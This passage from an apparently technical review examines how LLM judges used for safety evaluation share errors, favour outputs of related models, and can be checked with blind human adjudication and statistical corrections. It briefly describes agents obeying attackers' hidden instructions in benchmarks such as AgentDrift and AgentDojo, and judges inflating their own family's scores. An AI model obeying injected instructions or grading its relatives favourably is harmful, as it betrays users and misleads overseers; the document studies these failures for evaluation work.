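|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, although a developer would need trusted labels to identify that judge. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. On MNLI, weighting judges by their accuracy gave 72.2%, and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates their accuracy from the votes alone, gave 70.7%.

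All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong. These items are more ambiguous than many in safety datasets, so the 9.1% may not apply to safety labels. The result is still a reason to check more of the unanimous labels in an answer key like the one for ATBench's first release, where people reviewed only a fifth of them.

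Simulated panels of ten people, with labels drawn at random from the 100 human answers to each item, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority vote of those same people, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 judges and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same three inference tasks. They also tested a different panel of 32 on a task closer to safety labelling, using 1,000 online comments that had each been rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. That panel had 1.68 effective votes, equivalent to an average error correlation of about 0.58. Its split of votes matched the split among the human raters about as well as 1.5 randomly drawn human labels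 would.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were more varied. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the gains.

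### Leading judges on safety data

Hossain and colleagues measured the independence of judges using 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that marks one reply in each pair as preferred. They compared a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with three Gemini models, five small open-weight models, and combinations of these groups.

| Panel | Members' average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
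|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| These six together | 68% | 0.41 | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Five open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, yet when one was wrong, another was also wrong 72% of the time, 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Adding the open-weight models to the six commercial ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.96 to 3.11 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%.

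Most of that gain in accuracy came from having fewer ties, which the researchers count as errors. The published shares imply that the majority chose the wrong reply in 83 pairs with six judges and in 82 with eleven, while ties fell from 15 to 4. The eleven-judge majority was about as accurate as GPT, Claude and Grok were on average when each judged alone. On RewardBench, where the open-weight models were much weaker than the others, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the highest majority accuracy (93.3%, against 91.5% for all eleven), even though it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

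Wrong labels in the dataset could make good judges' errors look correlated. If three judges were each right on 90% of pairs, with unrelated errors, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, each judge would appear to be 70% accurate and their error correlation would appear to be 0.57. Both numbers are very close to the published figures for GPT, Claude and Grok. But randomly wrong labels would affect the other judges too, and the correlation between commercial and open-weight judges would be between 0.3 and 0.4. The measured value was 0.17. Wrong labels may account for some of the 0.60 correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok, but probably not most of it.

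Some pairs may be hard for all judges, which could also explain the correlation. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair lowered the average correlation among the six commercial judges only from 0.42 to 0.38. Adjusting for how hard the other commercial judges found it lowered the correlation to 0.19. The second adjustment is harder to interpret, because a pair that most commercial judges get wrong counts as difficult even if they get it wrong because of a shared blind spot.

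### Why different developers are not enough

Judges from different companies sometimes have more correlated errors than judges from the same company. In the PKU-SafeRLHF test, commercial judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.32 among the three Gemini models. On RewardBench the two figures were almost equal (0.42 and 0.40).

The open-weight results differ by dataset. Hossain and colleagues ran each of the five models with two prompts, one asking for the better reply and one asking for a score for each reply. On RewardBench, the same model's errors under the two prompts were less correlated than the errors of different models (0.14 against 0.21). On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, they were more correlated, by 0.19. The RewardBench result may reflect the prompts, which sometimes led the same model to make opposite mistakes.

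Kohli found a small family effect on MNLI, with an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. But the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. In a much larger survey of models, Kim and colleagues found clearly higher correlations between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. They also found higher correlations between more accurate models, which helps to reconcile these results. A developer who picks the strongest model from each company avoids the errors shared by models from the same company, but selects for those shared by accurate models. When Kohli did this with the seven families, the effective number was 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine judges.

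### Counting votes as separate evidence

Ignoring correlation can also make the difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare the systems' answers to 100 prompts, they produce 1,000 votes. A statistical test that treats the votes as independent will overstate the evidence, because the ten votes on each pair of answers largely repeat each other.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on RewardBench with the ten open-weight judges, whose average error correlation was 0.206. At that level, a test that pools the judges' votes understates the variance by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.206, or 2.85. They drew thousands of samples of 100 pairs of answers and ran two tests on each, the pooled test and one that counted each pair once. On pairs that tested whether a reply stays on topic, the pooled test was significant in 79% of samples and the other test in 52%. Only the pooled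 test was significant in 28% of samples, compared with 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instructions.

One side really was better in these comparisons, so the additional significant results weren't necessarily false. But when two systems are equally good, understating the variance by a factor of 2.85 would give a test designed for a 5% false positive rate an actual rate of about 25%. Counting each pair once avoids this without an estimate of the correlation, but it doesn't correct pairs that most judges get wrong.

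### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Panels are better at reducing self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found large self-preference in some single judges in their checklist experiments, and also tested a committee of five judges from different families that decided by majority vote. The table shows the ratio of how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, and the same ratio when the committee graded the same outputs.

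| Model | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, committee | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the committee significantly lowered the ratio for every model except Qwen. None of the changes on IFEval was significant on its own.

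GPT-5's vote alone can't explain its remaining ratio of 4.18, because a program that failed a test needed at least two other judges to pass it. Those judges also passed GPT-5's failed programs more readily than other models', perhaps because GPT-5's mistakes were subtler. Gemma's ratio may be only 0.41 because its failures were easy to spot.

Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence that judges share mistakes by examining LiveCodeBench tests that every model's program failed. The judges graded 1,850 items, each pairing one program with one of these tests. The correct verdict was always "fail", so judges could agree beyond chance about which items to pass only by making the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). On IFEval, alpha was 0.31, but from only 60 items.

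A majority vote can correct one judge's favouritism, but not a mistake that most of the judges share. Suppose three judges grade 100 unsafe replies written by a model related to one of the judges. The related judge passes 20 of them out of favouritism, which the other two reject, and 10 more because none of the three recognises the veiled danger in them. The majority vote corrects all 20 cases of favouritism but none of the 10 shared mistakes. Adding two more judges with the same blind spot would only change the vote on those 10 from 3–0 to 5–0. Averaging the scores instead of voting only reduces the favouritism, since a three-point bonus from one of three judges still raises the average by one point.

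*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this limit in fact-checking. Its method looks for panels whose judges tend to miss the same false claims, and sends "accept" verdicts with a high risk of shared error to be checked against evidence.

### A different kind of judge with the same errors

A judge built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like a classifier, a decision model receives an item and a fixed list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing text. The paper compared both with fast, low-cost models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human-labelled items, such as essays, dialogues and medical advice.

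The study took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used rating scales, 84 errors in all, and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong ratings. It estimated how often this would happen by chance from the rate at which each language model gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
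|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The pattern did not hold on learner essays, where the language models repeated Decider's confident errors no more often than expected by chance.

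The overlap limits what the two kinds of judge can add to each other. No jury that took the median rating was significantly more accurate than its best member. In a simulation, a decision model answered first and passed its less certain verdicts to one of the three language models. This gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off, chosen using the correct answers. It could still save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

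Shared training data may explain part of the overlap. Decider is a tuned version of a Qwen model, and its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to the OpenAI judge in the study, to label synthetic examples. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, so it is unclear whether Jev's errors have a similar origin.

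## Designs for independent adjudication

A panel of judges can't correct a mistake that most of its members share, so finding such mistakes requires labels from outside the pipeline. Independent adjudication means deciding the correct label without using the models or instructions of the pipeline under test, or seeing its labels. Few developers have the resources to replace every part of a pipeline, so they need to know which problem each replacement solves.

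### Separating the roles

The table shows what happens when a developer gives one role to an unrelated party and leaves the others as they are.

| Separated role | Link this breaks | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test's taxonomy | Shared taxonomy: the test can include harms that the training data omits | Wrong labels, a related judge |
| Generating the data | Shared generator and judge: the judge no longer grades a relative's style | Omitted harms, wrong labels |
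| Labelling the test | Shared answer key, and related filtering if the new labeller also decides which items to keep | Omitted harms, a judge that favours its relatives |
| Judging | Shared generator and judge | Omitted harms, wrong labels, mistakes common to unrelated models |
| Making the final decision | The developer no longer confirms its own labels | Anything missing from the evidence, such as omitted harms and discarded items |

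A model that discards an item during filtering has in effect labelled it. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B generate 12,536 records of agents at work, many of them containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and then had the same model check the records. A group of 1,500 records describes legitimate work that merely looks suspicious, such as a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address. Llama rejected 1,494 of these, mostly because it mistook the harmless content for an attack.

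The researchers noticed the problem and didn't filter by Llama's verdicts. Filtering would have removed nearly all the harmless records that look suspicious, and a guard that flags anything suspicious would have scored better on the rest. A generator that checks its own work can therefore be much too strict as well as too lenient.

Clinical trials offer a precedent for independent adjudication. *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications* describes a trial in which a committee decides whether each patient had a lung complication after surgery. The committee works independently of the team running the trial and doesn't know which drug the patient received. The equivalent for a guard model would be adjudicators who neither built the guard nor benefit from its score. ATBench's five reviewers, by contrast, belonged to the author team.

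### A blind procedure

A full procedure for checking a set of safety labels could run as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, including those on which all the models agree.
2. Hide the planned label, the name of the generator and the judge's verdict.
3. Have two qualified people label each item separately.
4. Send disputes to a third person, who doesn't see the first two labels.
5. Let everyone answer "undecidable".
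6. Have everyone record their reasons, and keep the original labels after a dispute is settled.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, comes close to this. Two experts labelled 198 outputs from eight models. They saw the instruction, the earlier steps, a screenshot and the safety rules, but not the model's name, the reference label, the automatic score or each other's verdicts. They could flag an item as ambiguous, and a third expert adjudicated. On the 40 borderline outputs, the first two experts agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75.

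The qualifications a labeller needs depend on the type of harm. For CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had one clinical psychologist label replies about mental illness and emotional dependency, while 30 parents labelled most of the other categories. With only one psychologist, they could not measure how often a second would have agreed.

The adjudicators also need a definition of harm. If they use the pipeline's taxonomy, they can check whether the models applied it correctly. Some of them need to label without it to check whether the taxonomy itself is sensible. The parents began this way, judging replies as parents without a formal policy.

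*Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* describes a detailed model for resolving disputes in a trial that counts cases of gastrointestinal bleeding. The committee first reaches consensus on 20 practice cases. Two adjudicators then review each case and discuss any disagreement by video. If they still disagree, a third reviews the case without seeing their verdicts. The same person is one of the first two adjudicators for every patient, which helps consistency but lets that person's habits influence every case. The more persuasive adjudicator may also prevail in discussion, so the labels from before the discussion are worth keeping.

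Recording adjudicators' reasons helps show whether they disagree about what happened in a record or about what counts as harm. A third vote can settle a disagreement about what happened, but a disagreement about harm may call for a clearer definition, which is also why "undecidable" should be an allowed answer. Suppose adjudicators can decide 90 of 100 items and a guard is right on 80 of those. Its accuracy on all 100 is then between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the undecidable items are counted as correct. Forcing adjudicators to decide those ten would produce a single figure but hide the uncertainty.

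Some evidence suggests that this much care is not always worthwhile. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* pooled 14 trials in which both local investigators and a central committee classified the outcomes. The estimated treatment effects were almost the same either way (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.95 to 1.10). *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* likewise found no substantial change in a trial with 4,881 patients, and concluded that a committee may add little when investigators are well trained and don't know who received which treatment.

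In a trial, investigators who don't know which treatment each participant received tend to make mistakes about equally often in both groups, so the comparison stays roughly fair. But a judge related to one of the models under test may make more mistakes in that model's favour. The trial results suggest that a developer should prioritise blinding judges over setting up an elaborate committee.

### Why checking disagreements is not enough

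Adjudicators can save time by reviewing only the items on which the judge and the answer key disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, then use another test to settle the conflicting results. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it produces biased estimates.

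In the earlier example, the judge was wrong on 20% of items, the key on 10% and both on 9.2%. Out of 1,000 items, the judge and the key agree on 884, including 92 on which both are wrong, and disagree on 116. Perfect reviewers of those 116 would find that the judge was right on 8 and the key on 108. Correcting the key on those 8 raises the judge's score from 88.4% to 89.2%, although its true accuracy is 80%, because the 92 shared errors are still counted as correct.

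With only two labels, the score after such a review is

$$1 - a + c$$

where *a* is the judge's error rate and *c* is the share of items on which both are wrong. The review can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, because the judge keeps its credit for every item on which it agreed with the key. A random sample of 100 of the agreed items would contain about 10 of the shared mistakes.

The score of one meningitis test rose in this way. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 results that conflicted with the reference and left 34 unresolved. After they corrected the figures using the resolved cases, the share of positive cases that the new test detected "improved to 95.3%". In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers took the safer approach of investigating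 and reporting the conflicts without recalculating the joint infection test's performance.

A similar selection affects *Paved with True Intents* (2026), in which people relabelled borderline prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. The prompts came from those that a strong guard model had apparently misclassified. On 27.5% of them, the new safe-or-unsafe label differed from the original and so agreed with the guard. This is good evidence that some of the original labels were wrong. But it is little help in estimating how many labels are wrong in the whole dataset, and it provides no evidence about prompts that the guard and the original labels both got wrong.

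*The effect of SENATOR* describes a clinical trial that counts harmful drug reactions and includes agreed cases in its independent review without reviewing all of them in full. Even if the local investigator is certain about a case and a second staff member agrees, a committee member who hasn't seen their assessment reviews it. If the committee member disagrees with them, another member joins the review. Members can't review cases from their own hospital, much as a developer might bar a judge model from grading models from its own family.

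Reviewing only disagreements is enough to determine which of two systems is more accurate. When both give the same yes-or-no verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* used this method to compare an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor, and experts had to review only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The study also estimated the updated model's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation. But the 87.5% estimate required other inputs with their own uncertainty, because disagreements alone can't show how often both models are wrong.

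### How far people agree

Human labels are independent of the models only if people work without seeing the models' answers, and even then the labels can be wrong. Agreement between people varies widely with the kind of harm and the choice of items. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of model replies with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. *Paved with True Intents* reports a kappa of only 0.55 for its borderline prompts.

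*DisaBench* (2026) tests for harms to disabled people. When annotators marked replies as safe or harmful, kappa averaged 0.31, and they disagreed on 143 of 525 items. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and close to chance on replies that express pity (0.09). When the four annotators rated prompts, they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order but differed on how severe the harms were. Each also gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability. Their disagreements therefore came partly from different thresholds, which a third opinion would not remove.

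*PluriHarms* (2026) found a similar pattern with 100 people and 150 prompts. Annotators' education and experience of toxic content helped explain their ratings. A majority vote among people with similar backgrounds could make their shared view the official label.

Language models often agree with each other more than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of items, even when both models came from the same family. It notes, citing earlier research, that human annotators usually disagree more.

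Human adjudicators, like models, can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two adjudicators each mislabel 10% of items and a third, equally accurate, settles their disagreements. If all their errors are independent, 2.8% of the final labels are wrong. If the first two adjudicators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of items, and the third never sees those items. Choosing adjudicators with different training may therefore help more than adding another from the same team.

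### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Showing human labellers a model's answer can undo much of the benefit of using people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines and marked which of 20 themes appeared in each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions and others did not.

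| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, and the F1 score in the last column comes from plain text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the higher F1 score came entirely from the change in the human labels used as the answer key. Agreement among the human annotators also rose, which would normally suggest more reliable labels. Telling them the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

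The workers were paying attention, since they failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. They took no less time with suggestions but felt more confident. A Llama model's suggestions had a similar effect, raising Llama's own F1 score from 0.44 to 0.79. Without any suggestions, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better (0.62) than the human majority's, so the two models agreed on readings that people didn't share.

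Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and a subjective task, so safety experts might resist suggestions better. But experts who check a pipeline's labels do much the same job as those crowdworkers, and the labels they see are usually plausible.

A model's suggestions can still be useful after people have committed to an answer. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. The model caught some cues they had missed, such as the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. An audit of safety labels should still measure the model's accuracy against the first, blind answers, because labels that adjudicators revise only where the model disagrees have the same bias as discrepant analysis.

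### Crossed designs

The preference leakage experiments used a crossed design, in which every judge grades every generator's student models. Suppose model families A and B each generate training data for one student, and the two students have the same base model and training prompts. A judge from each family then scores both students' safety out of 100.

| | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
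|---|---|---|
| Student trained on A's data | 88 | 78 |
| Student trained on B's data | 80 | 87 |

The average own-family advantage is the mean of the two own-family scores minus the mean of the two cross-family scores:

$$\frac{88+87}{2} - \frac{80+78}{2} = 87.5 - 79 = 8.5$$

Each student and each judge appears once in each average, so a safer student or a more lenient judge raises both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A developer who used only family A's judge would see A's student lead by 8 points but couldn't tell whether the student was safer or the judge favoured it.

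Like the preference leakage score, this average doesn't show how much each judge contributes. The two judges' bonuses add up to 17 points. If A's judge gives all 17, B's student is really 9 points better, but if B's judge gives them all, A's student is 8 points better. An unrelated judge can help separate the two bonuses. If it is fair to both students and gives A's student 77 and B's student 78, then A's judge adds 9 points for its own student and B's judge adds 8.

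Like the regression that Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used, a crossed design detects only differences between judges. It misses mistakes that both judges make about both students, and it can't show whether a judge's higher score for its own student is undeserved. Blind human labels on the same replies would help with both problems. Training several students on each family's data would show how much the scores vary by chance.

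### Source documents and another model family

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li and colleagues ran part of a crossed design on systems that write long reports. Their answer key is a set of question-and-answer pairs that a good report should cover, and a language model drafts each pair from a source document. They used such keys to rank 59 systems from a TREC task on multilingual news. Ten of the systems used Llama to generate similar questions before writing, so a key written by Llama might favour them.

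The researchers compared each ranking with one based on human-written questions and answers. Kendall's tau was 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the key and 0.319 when Llama did. Under the Llama key, the ten related systems formed a separate group with inflated scores. Both models drafted their keys from source documents, so using source documents was not enough to prevent the inflation.

Li and colleagues nevertheless credit both precautions together, and they expect that the ten systems would gain in the same way from Claude's key if they ran on Claude. They didn't test that combination, which would complete the crossed design. Without it, some of the difference could come from Llama writing worse keys, and its questions were less tailored to what the user had asked for.

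The advantage of Claude's key also depends on who checks the reports. In the figures above, a language model checked them against the human-written key. When people also did the checking, the Claude and Llama keys both had a tau of 0.505 with the human ranking, though Claude's key kept a lead on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 against 0.287). The Claude version also wasn't fully independent of Llama, because it used Llama to choose between duplicate questions and remove implausible answers. Using another model family to write the key is a sensible precaution, but this experiment doesn't establish how much protection it gives.

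### Checking what an agent did

When testing agents, evaluators can sometimes use software to check the result instead of judging whether it was harmful. To test whether an email agent obeyed an attacker, for instance, a program can search the test mailbox for a message to the attacker's address. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe, uses formal functions of this kind to check 629 attacks in a simulated environment. Such a check doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and it gives the same answer every time.

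Checking an agent's results can still miss harm, because someone has to decide in advance which result to look for. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a test of web agents in which simple attacks diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. A check for only the full goal would count most of the diverted agents as safe.

In their own data, the agent's actions named an email address outside the user's company and contacts in 53.7% of the records in which an attack succeeded and 10.0% of the ordinary ones. A simple rule that flags such addresses catches many data thefts, but it can't detect an agent deleting a file or changing a patient's record.

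An agent may also cause no harm because it is not capable enough to finish a dangerous task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* therefore gives incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions a separate label unless they are unsafe. Without that label, an agent could look safer simply because it is less capable.

Checking an agent's results requires an environment in which the agent actually acts. In AgentDrift, ATBench and AgentDoG's training set, models also wrote the tools' replies, so a program can check only what those models wrote.

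### Recorded derivations

Another option is to split a safety label into smaller decisions and record each one. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B label each prompt and reply with a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into a verdict. Under one rule, for example, a refusal is justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked for a method or steps. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines which of two replies the student should learn to prefer.

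The researchers could recompute all 465 training labels from the stored attributes without calling the model again. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to confirm that no two rules could give conflicting verdicts. Of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, 476 matched no rule, so the system gives no verdict on them. A reader who disputes a label can trace it to a particular attribute, rule or ranking.

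However, recomputing a label from a wrong attribute gives the same wrong label. Six people labelled 200 prompts to check Llama's work. Llama marked 43 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions when the people's most common answer was that they didn't. The published scores imply that it marked 73 prompts this way in total. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can get a helpful answer labelled "harmful compliance" and a needless refusal labelled justified. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how often it changed the final label, and nobody checked the attributes of the replies.

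If a user asks for a dangerous method and the reply offers useful, safe information instead, the rules classify the reply as harmful compliance, because no attribute records whether the information is safe. Llama also failed to return usable attributes for 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, because it answered with a refusal or a message of support. These were its only failures, so the overall failure rate of 4% understates the problem in this category.

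Lyu and Rahmani also had Llama judge the replies directly. Its preferences matched the rule-based labels on 350 of 443 pairs, but Lyu and Rahmani caution that the two may agree because the same model supplied both. Adjudicators could start with the 93 pairs on which the two methods disagreed, where the recorded attributes would help them find the cause. They would also need to label a random sample of the other 350 without seeing either method's result, because Llama may have made the same mistake twice on those pairs.

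## Correcting scores with a sample of independent labels

Adjudicators can rarely label a whole test set, but a developer can use even a modest sample of their labels to correct a judge's score for the full set. These labels have to be independent of the judge. If they come from an answer key written by a related model, the same correction gives a wrong score with a narrow margin of error.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

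Suppose a judge has graded a very large number of a model's replies and flagged 4% of them as unsafe. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some harmful replies. If θ is the true share of unsafe replies, then

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for θ to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

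$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Say the judge's specificity is 99%. If its sensitivity is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.94, or 3.2%. If its sensitivity is 60%, the rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or 5.1%. The table shows how the same verdicts on 10,000 replies could lead to either rate.

| | Independent, correct labels | Related answer key |
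|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled unsafe | 508 | 321 |
| Of these, replies the judge flagged | 305 | 305 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| Replies labelled safe that the judge flagged | 95 of 9,492 | 95 of 9,679 |
| Corrected rate | 5.1% | 3.2% |

The related key labels 187 harmful replies as safe, and the judge passed all of them. Because they don't count as misses, the judge's sensitivity looks much higher than it is.

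This can change a decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They calculate what share of replies the judge would flag at that limit, then set the pass mark lower to allow for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. At a 5% limit, a judge with 60% sensitivity would flag 3.95% of replies, and one with 95% sensitivity would flag 5.7%. In the example, the judge flags 4% of the model's replies, but 5.1% are unsafe. The model fails the test with the correct labels and passes with 1,000 labels from the related key.

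When harm is rare, the corrected rate also depends heavily on specificity. Suppose people check 200 safe replies and find that the judge flagged two. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.4% to 99.9%. If sensitivity is 60%, the corrected rate varies from 0.8% to 6.5% over that range.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it rests on the variance

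$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{N}+\frac{\theta^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}\right]$$

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *N* judged items, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of items that people labelled unsafe and safe. Adding judge verdicts shrinks only the first term. The quantity Se + Sp − 1, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak judge makes the interval very wide. In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled items, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

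### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\text{human}_j-\text{judge}_j)$$

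Each label or verdict is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies from the example and find 51 unsafe, while the judge flagged 40 of the same 1,000. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is 4.0% + 1.1% = 5.1%, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 6.1%.

If the related key supplies the labels instead, it marks 32 of the 1,000 as unsafe. The difference is −0.8 points and the estimate is 3.2%. The interval is narrower, at 2.6% to 3.9%, because the judge disagrees with a related key less often than with correct labels. Prediction-powered inference estimates how often the labeller would mark an item unsafe, so it removes only the judge's errors that the labeller doesn't share.

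A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on all items} - \text{judge's average on the sample})$$

This is very close to the original method at λ = 1 and ignores the judge at λ = 0. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.74 in the example. The table applies variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example with 1,000 randomly sampled, correct labels.

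| Method | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than one made from the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen uses those labels only to measure the judge's error rates, whereas PPI++ also uses them to count unsafe replies directly. With PPI++, the 1,000 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,780 would without the judge.

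A weak judge adds much less. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels). The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The human labels alone would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

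### Random samples and correct labels

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the items being evaluated, or a sample with known selection probabilities, which the developer can use to reweight it. Suppose the developer wants more examples of harm and collects 1,000 labelled replies, half of them unsafe. The judge misses 200 of the 500 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5 of the 500 safe ones. The judge's unsafe rate is therefore 19.5 points too low in this sample, and correcting by that difference without reweighting gives an estimate of 23.5% instead of 5.1%.

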